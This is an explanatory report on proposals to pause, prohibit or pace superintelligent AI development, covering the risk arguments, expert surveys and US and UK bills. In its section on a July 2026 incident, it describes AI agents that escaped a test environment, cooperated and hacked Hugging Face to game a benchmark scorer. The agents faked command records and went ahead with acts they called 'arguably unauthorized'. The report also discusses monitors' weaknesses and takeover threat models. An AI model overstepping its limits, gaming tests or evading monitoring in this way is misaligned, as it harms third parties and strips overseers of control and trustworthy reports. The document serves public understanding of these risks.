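# Legal mandates to halt or redirect research toward superintelligent AI

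## What are people asking governments to do, and how did the calls begin?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would exceed human ability across most kinds of thinking. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, politicians and eventually some of the companies' own staff have asked governments to stop, slow or steer that work. They fear disempowerment, in which humans lose the ability to decide their own future. Some want a mandate, meaning a legal duty backed by penalties, and others would accept less. To tell their demands apart, readers need some idea of how companies build these systems.

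### How companies build a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. To make one, developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips working together. Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt. Developers also collect enormous amounts of text, computer code and images. They now routinely use AI tools to generate some of this data, write training code and design hardware, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI.

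A training run turns the data into a model. The model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. The chips feed it a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the weights very slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words, for weeks or months. By the end, hundreds of billions of weights or more hold what the model has learned, and no engineer has written its behaviour by hand. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training, and much of the worry about control comes from this uncertainty.

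The raw model continues a text well but follows instructions badly. Developers therefore train it further on sample answers, human ratings, and mathematics or programming problems where a computer can check the result. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the international assessment, noted that improvements in ability come increasingly from this later stage, called post-training. Finally, the company deploys the model by opening it to customers or by publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run them, which makes it an open-weight model. The company may also keep the model for its own staff, and a rule that applied only at release would not cover that use.

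Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 100 days come to about 3.5 × 10^25. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model. The largest runs likely passed 10^26 in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the international report. That is 25 times the DeepSeek-R1 figure. Regulators like the measure because they can count chips and hours. It becomes a less reliable guide to ability over time, since better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same compute every year.

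Definitions of superintelligence vary in ways that would matter in a statute. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition, defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the press release for the same petition, sets a lower threshold of "most cognitive tasks". Scher and colleagues define it as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They use a separate term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for systems at human level in every cognitive domain, and they expect AGI to come first.

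Many of the people behind these calls are alarmed by how quickly AGI might lead to superintelligence. An AI that could do much of the work of designing and training new AI systems might build a successor faster than people could, and that successor might build the next one faster still, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, so they want development to stop before anyone builds an AGI capable of starting it.

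### Four requests

Four kinds of measures appear in the public calls made since 2023, sometimes two in the same document. A *pause* stops a defined kind of development for a time. A *prohibition* has no end date, or ends only when stated conditions hold. *Pacing* lets development continue but limits how fast capabilities improve. *Redirection* moves researchers and money away from general, autonomous systems and toward narrower tools or safety work. Most of the documents are vague about who would decide.

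### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, brought the idea of a pause to a wide public. The Institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, immediately and for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit.

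This was a narrow demand. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. It suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by a threshold of training compute, used as a proxy, but gave no figure. It also conceded that the governance FLI wanted, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm, would take longer than six months. The letter contained no formal test for resuming, only the principle that developers should wait to build powerful systems until they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

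The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. By 31 March the Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among the signatories. However, people had maliciously added false names before the Institute tightened its checks.

None of the major AI companies heeded the call for a pause, according to O'Brien (2025) in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, and the letter's most prominent signatory, Elon Musk, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. No government imposed a moratorium either. Staff at the Future of Life Institute had believed that the laboratories would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to carry on. Later in 2023, many leading AI figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence warning that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and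 nuclear war but did not call for a halt to any work.

### The 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025 the Institute published a thirty-word statement, this time making a demand with no expiry date. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold: most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

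RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) reported that more than 700 people had signed the statement at its launch. They included Turing Award-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Donald Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety soon put the total above 50,000. The Institute's own pages give higher, undated counts. The statement's site lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition that the group Ekō ran with the same text, and another page lists 134,015.

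The statement doesn't specify who would certify a scientific consensus or how public support would be measured, and supporters have interpreted it very differently. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, told the organisers it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Hardin also presented it as something other than an effort to slow AI down.

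Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice, and it is much more demanding than Russell's description. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee a halt that might last decades. Member states would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research into better algorithms. The upper limit is a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and a hundredth of what the largest runs likely used in 2025. People could keep using existing models, but no company could train a new one at frontier scale. The limit is so low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and setting it too high could be disastrous. Russell's description fits the statement's wording well enough. The treaty is one estimate of what enforcing that wording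 would take, so someone could sign the statement in good faith and still reject the treaty.

Both of the Institute's campaigns also call for redirecting research. The 2023 signatories wanted developers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust, among other things. In 2025 Hardin described the alternative to superintelligence as controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. Research would shift away from ever more general systems while other AI work continued or grew. The 2023 signatories left this change to the developers and did not say how long it should last. In 2025 it was proposed alongside the prohibition, so presumably it would last at least as long. Neither document has a rule for distinguishing a powerful tool from a general system.

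### "Pacing the Frontier"

The next large call came from Anthropic, an AI company, which wrote in a post on 4 June 2026 that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (covered in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Its condition was that several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, agree to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026).

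In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the benchmark OpenAI was testing them on (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Days later, on 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed for a slowdown, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

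This request would not itself stop any research. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if the world needed to, but they did not specify how much, for how long, who would order a slowdown or what would end it. This vagueness helped them collect signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi praised it because people could sign without agreeing that the time for a slowdown had come or on how grave the danger was. Among OpenAI's staff alone, Dean Ball signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban in the near future. Another signatory said they were "not in favor of stopping". The number of signatures therefore indicates support for preparation but is poor evidence of support for a halt. Nate Soares of the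 Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording played down the danger.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signature list from launch day, counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Anthropic supplied 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison described the statement soon afterwards. Set against staff numbers on LinkedIn, an estimate that thezvi reproduced, the signatories came to about 10 percent of Anthropic's workforce, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. That is a small minority, though an unusually senior one. It included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

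By early September, Fortune (2026) reported, both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation, but both were also said to be working on new and more powerful models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who had grasped the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

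Campaigners meanwhile called for limits on recursive self-improvement. On 28 September, after a group of heads of state had called for international control of frontier models, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use*, urged countries to press companies to limit the practice at once, until research had made it safe. He credited the demand to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. Like the 2025 prohibition, the proposed limit would last until a condition was met and has no fixed end date, but it covers one method of building AI, not the goal of superintelligence. In November, Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's president, went further in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), saying that Anthropic should immediately stop its own drive toward self-improving AI and push for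 binding legislation that would make its competitors stop too.

By then, legislators had already taken up the cause with bills in the US Congress and the UK Parliament in September 2026. A statute would bind the companies, which had been free to ignore the 2023 letter.

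## Why do advocates think only a law can prevent human disempowerment?

Advocates of a mandate usually make their case in steps. They word them differently, but the argument comes to this:

1. Companies may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody can reliably make such a system do what people intend.
3. If people lost control of it, they might never get it back.
4. Competition keeps any one company from stopping alone.
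5. Therefore the state has to compel all of them to stop.

The argument depends on all of the first four claims being true. A reader who gave each a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance of all four at about 24 percent. Most advocates would reply that a one-in-four chance of humanity losing control of its future is easily enough to justify a law. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large a risk a government should tolerate.

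### Could superintelligence come soon?

The best evidence that AI could come to build its own successors is that it already does part of the work. OpenAI uses agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to help with its research. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks staff gave them in October 2026 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing complex code for running finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

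By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) recorded "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google DeepMind's own AI research, although AI was taking over some parts of it. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

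The two companies measured different things, so both could be right. OpenAI counted tasks, while Google looked at the overall speed of its research. Suppose half of a project's time goes to tasks like OpenAI's and the other half to waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips. If agents did 46 percent of the tasks instantly, the project would still take 77 percent as long as before, making it only about 1.3 times as fast.

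Google's account has also shifted. At the end of November its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is well short of AI doing that work alone. The claim also comes from an interview, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

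The most detailed outside assessment comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take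 much of the assessment on trust.

Whether a doubling of speed leads to superintelligence depends on how much research effort each further gain in capability takes. If better AI does more research, each doubling of capability also roughly doubles the research effort available for the next one. Progress then keeps getting faster if the next doubling needs less than twice the effort, but slows down if it needs more, even with AI doing all the work. Mowshowitz reported that METR had seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

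The best objection is that current tests may not measure the right thing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, pointed out that most evaluations use tasks where success is easy to check. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that extend a trend on short tasks to full automation. It is a weaker reason to rule out superintelligence within several years, since all three researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, warned that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure, so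 the remaining gap may become harder to measure too.

### Can anyone make such a system do what people intend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case that nobody can control a superintelligent AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Training favours outputs that score well, but developers don't choose the goals a model ends up with. Many different goals could produce the same good scores in training and then lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, yet people now buy sweeteners containing almost no energy. A system much smarter than its makers could also act in ways that nobody had been able to test.

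A common reply is that the comparison with evolution is too pessimistic, because developers can inspect a model, test it repeatedly and retrain it when it misbehaves, and a model that learned from human writing starts with a good understanding of what people want. Critics of this reply agree that a superintelligence would understand human wishes but doubt that understanding them would make it care about them.

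### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The most closely studied real case in this dispute is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. It had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions, worked together, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release was mainly responsible.

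Two METR staff and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They estimated in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. They described these agents as often unreliable, so the figures are approximate.

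The agents were trying to pass a test, but many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon found a way to produce the expected answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more emphasis on agents looking up solutions. OpenAI's version of the test never made the check they were worried about, so their efforts didn't improve their scores.

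Agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part, although some agents declined on ethical grounds. At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked records of commands. All the fakes METR saw were small trials, and the agents wanted to fool the scorer. They "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

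The known harm was limited. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some code repositories, but Hugging Face found that no altered software had gone out to users (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, 2026). They also got into four accounts on four other services, which OpenAI considered much less serious (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

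OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alarm until three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. One of OpenAI's teams had already seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can work together for days toward an aim their developers never gave them, but weak evidence that today's agents seek power for its own sake or that safeguards can't work. OpenAI had left out protections that it gives its customers. In later tests, restoring the usual instructions and software around the model reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own estimates,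 and its agreement with METR excluded both the effectiveness of safeguards and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

METR documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Advocates of a ban take little comfort from the successes of monitoring, because monitors work best on agents that write down their plans and don't try to hide them from people. A superintelligence might not write its plans down, and might try to hide them. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

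### Could people recover from a failure?

The faster route to disempowerment is a takeover by a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what people intended. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a system could seek control without hating anyone, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers, energy and money, and with nobody able to switch the system off. It would also have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win, so people might not get a second attempt. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, argued in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that such a system would be "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other.

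In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried about a lesser disaster that could come much sooner. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one in July could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's judgement, and he gave no calculation for it.

Humans could also lose power more slowly, without any AI rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. As AI becomes cheaper and better in these roles, institutions depend less on people. A government that lives on revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some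 oil-rich states today. Employers who refuse to replace their staff with AI lose business to those who do. These losses also reinforce one another, since people with less economic power have less political influence, and so less chance of regaining power by voting.

The strongest objection to both accounts is that they leave out people's ability to respond. Taking over the world would require far more than breaking into computers, and in July Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off access. A displacement that takes decades gives voters many opportunities to change taxes, ownership and law. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that each opportunity is less useful than the one before. Their account also creates a problem for supporters of a ban. AI could displace people from most of their roles without becoming superintelligent, so a law that covered only superintelligence would leave much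 of this displacement possible.

### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey on the question. In late 2023, the team contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, replied. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was about 16 percent because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

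The answers should not carry much weight as measurements. The median rose to 10 percent when different respondents were asked specifically about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Few respondents had probably thought about the number before, and researchers who worry about the risk may have been more willing to reply.

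*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a more demanding exercise, in which 169 people spent several months in 2022 making forecasts, exchanging arguments and revising their estimates. The group included 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 80 specialists in various risks. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters and AI specialists. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI specialist put it at 3 percent. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2 and 12 percent.

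Both studies predate the agents and automated research of 2026. The superforecasters later underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by more than the specialists did. That is some reason to distrust their low estimates, though someone can misjudge the speed of a technology and still be right about its danger. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The estimates range from well under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, and no method exists for choosing among them. They do show that many people who build AI worry about catastrophe, but few are confident it will happen.

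### Why would a company not stop alone?

Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but a company that slowed alone would lose customers and investment, and its rivals would build the dangerous system anyway. In a true prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice for each company whatever the others do. The companies also face heavy financial pressure, since Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI.

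OpenAI's training pause after the July incident shows that a company can stop on its own for a while. The pause covered only part of the training of its latest models, but as of late August the company was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind, at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI stopped to repair a particular failure and meant to resume, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the goal of superintelligence.

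A deeper objection is that company leaders who sincerely want to slow down together aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is no longer their best choice whatever the others do. Game theorists call their situation a stag hunt, in which each hunter prefers to cooperate but only if the rest will too. Reliable proof of what rivals are doing might then be enough to sustain a slowdown without a law. Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees and can check whether a company is keeping its promises. But a stag hunt can collapse if one hunter leaves. A single well-funded company that preferred to race could bring the others back into the race, and only a government could stop it.

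### Does it follow that the state must compel them?

Several company leaders agree that governments must act. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's Pachocki has called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. Amodei wants governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company. He also noted that some useful coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

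Amodei accepts that AI is beginning to improve itself, that control is failing in places and that competition makes both problems worse, yet he says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Sobel looked at much the same evidence and proposed a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the UK, while seeking an international agreement to ban it everywhere. He quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. Whether a halt is necessary depends mostly on whether developers could learn to control such systems in the time a slower pace would give them.

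Governments also have their own reasons to race. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared the current competition to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A state that wanted superintelligence for itself could halt private companies and continue the work in secret, and a national law would not bind rival states.

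Kapoor and colleagues reject the way both the companies and many of their critics frame the choice. They think both sides focus on the technology because they assume superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. They expect AI to be transformative, but only as fast as people and organisations change. In their example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful work lies in making trials faster without making them less safe. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, made an earlier version of this argument and compared AI with electricity and the internet.

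They therefore want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, which roughly means that hospitals, banks, power networks and public bodies could withstand and recover from attacks and errors, whichever AI system caused them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on every developer building a well-behaved system or on keeping models out of the wrong hands. The July incident gives this view some support. Hugging Face afterwards improved its alerts so they reach a responder within minutes, which would help against any intruder, human or AI.

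Resilience works only if defenders survive the first attack and have time to learn from it. That assumption is reasonable for the AI systems of 2026, but much less certain for a system that could plan around human defences better than people could plan them. The slow institutions that delay AI's benefits might be just as slow to stop such a system. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

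## What would the bills now proposed forbid?

Two bills in the US Congress and one in the UK Parliament would outlaw some of the work that could lead to superintelligence. None has become law. Their sponsors have similar fears, but the bills would forbid different things. One US bill would ban a type of AI system, and the other would stop construction of the buildings where companies train and run AI. The UK bill would also ban superintelligence, and would make it a crime to work toward certain abilities and research aims that might lead to it.

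### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause a much larger group of systems.

The ban would apply to every person and organisation, and to development as well as deployment. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways: as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or as one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first definition was broader in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September. It would also have covered AGI, because it included systems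 that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

The pause would start at once and cover any system that took 10^25 or more operations to train. The largest runs of 2025 likely used more than ten times as many, so frontier training in the US would stop, though a developer could still train something like DeepSeek-R1. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by rushing out weak rules.

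From then on, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Developers would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The early plans matter because approval before release would not cover models that companies keep for internal use, such as the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of AI experts.

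Accounts differ on how the bill would treat dangerous capabilities. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan described self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks and subvert shutdown commands.

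A bill that banned models with abilities like those OpenAI's agents showed in July could outlaw existing models on the day it took effect, whereas under a bill that only required supervision, a company could repair its model and keep it.

Anyone who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* compared this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The maximum would apply only "in some cases", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves them. The sponsors' summary lists no lesser penalty for a company, and officials might hesitate to dissolve one that millions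 of customers depend on.

The bill would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence abroad through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements.

The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it, and Fortune described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It also has little time left, because bills lapse when a Congress ends and the current one ends in early January 2027. The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

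On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish standards and guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. Companies could ignore the standards and guidelines without penalty, so this bill is not a mandate in the sense used here.

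### The data centre moratorium

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had tried a different approach in March 2026. They presented their data centre bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would restrict construction but not research.

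From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading an AI data centre. Companies could keep using their existing data centres and train more capable models in them as algorithms improved. The bill doesn't define upgrading, so the ban might also prevent companies from replacing old chips with new ones.

It does define an AI data centre. A site qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts of power and is equipped for dense computing, meaning it has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts for a single rack of servers. This second test applies whatever the computers do, so a large, liquid-cooled supercomputer used only to forecast the weather would count as an AI data centre.

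The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require the federal government to approve AI products before release and ensure, among other things, that the products did not threaten the future of humanity. They would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would need local communities' consent and have to create union jobs.

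Most of these conditions are unrelated to losing control of AI. The moratorium would continue if data centres still pushed up electricity bills, even if researchers had found a proven way to control superintelligence. The conditions would bind Congress less than they appear to, since a later Congress could repeal the moratorium by an ordinary law without meeting any of them.

The Secretary of Energy would enforce the moratorium with subpoenas, written questions and inspections, and could make future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each data centre's finances, water use, noise, wages and much else. The bill contains no fines or prison terms, so a company that kept building would mainly risk a denial of future permits and, presumably, a court order to stop.

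The bill might have a larger effect abroad than at home. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centres in any country without comparable laws. To be comparable, a country's laws would have to cover the bill's whole list of conditions, including the ones on union jobs and electricity bills. The United States itself would not meet that standard on the day the export ban began, and even close allies probably would not at first.

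Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee the same day. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an entry on the legislation-tracking website Congress Docket, showed no further action by June. This bill will also lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Alex Sobel introduced the UK bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The details below come from ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. British MPs often publish the text of such bills only shortly before the first full debate, so Sobel's version may differ in places.

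ControlAI defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. It would be an offence to deploy or operate such a system intentionally. It would also be an offence to develop one, or help others develop one, intentionally or recklessly.

A developer could commit the intentional offence without aiming at superintelligence. The draft treats deliberate work to improve a "precursor skill" materially as helping to develop superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four such skills:

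- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into doing serious harm
- acquiring money that could pay for infrastructure or staff
- developing high-risk technology, such as weapons

Each of these abilities counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Suppose a security firm deliberately trained a model to break into networks on its own, so that customers could find and fix weaknesses in their systems. The firm could be guilty of the intentional offence, and could not defend itself by showing that the work was meant to be useful, followed a voluntary code or was a sideline to other research.

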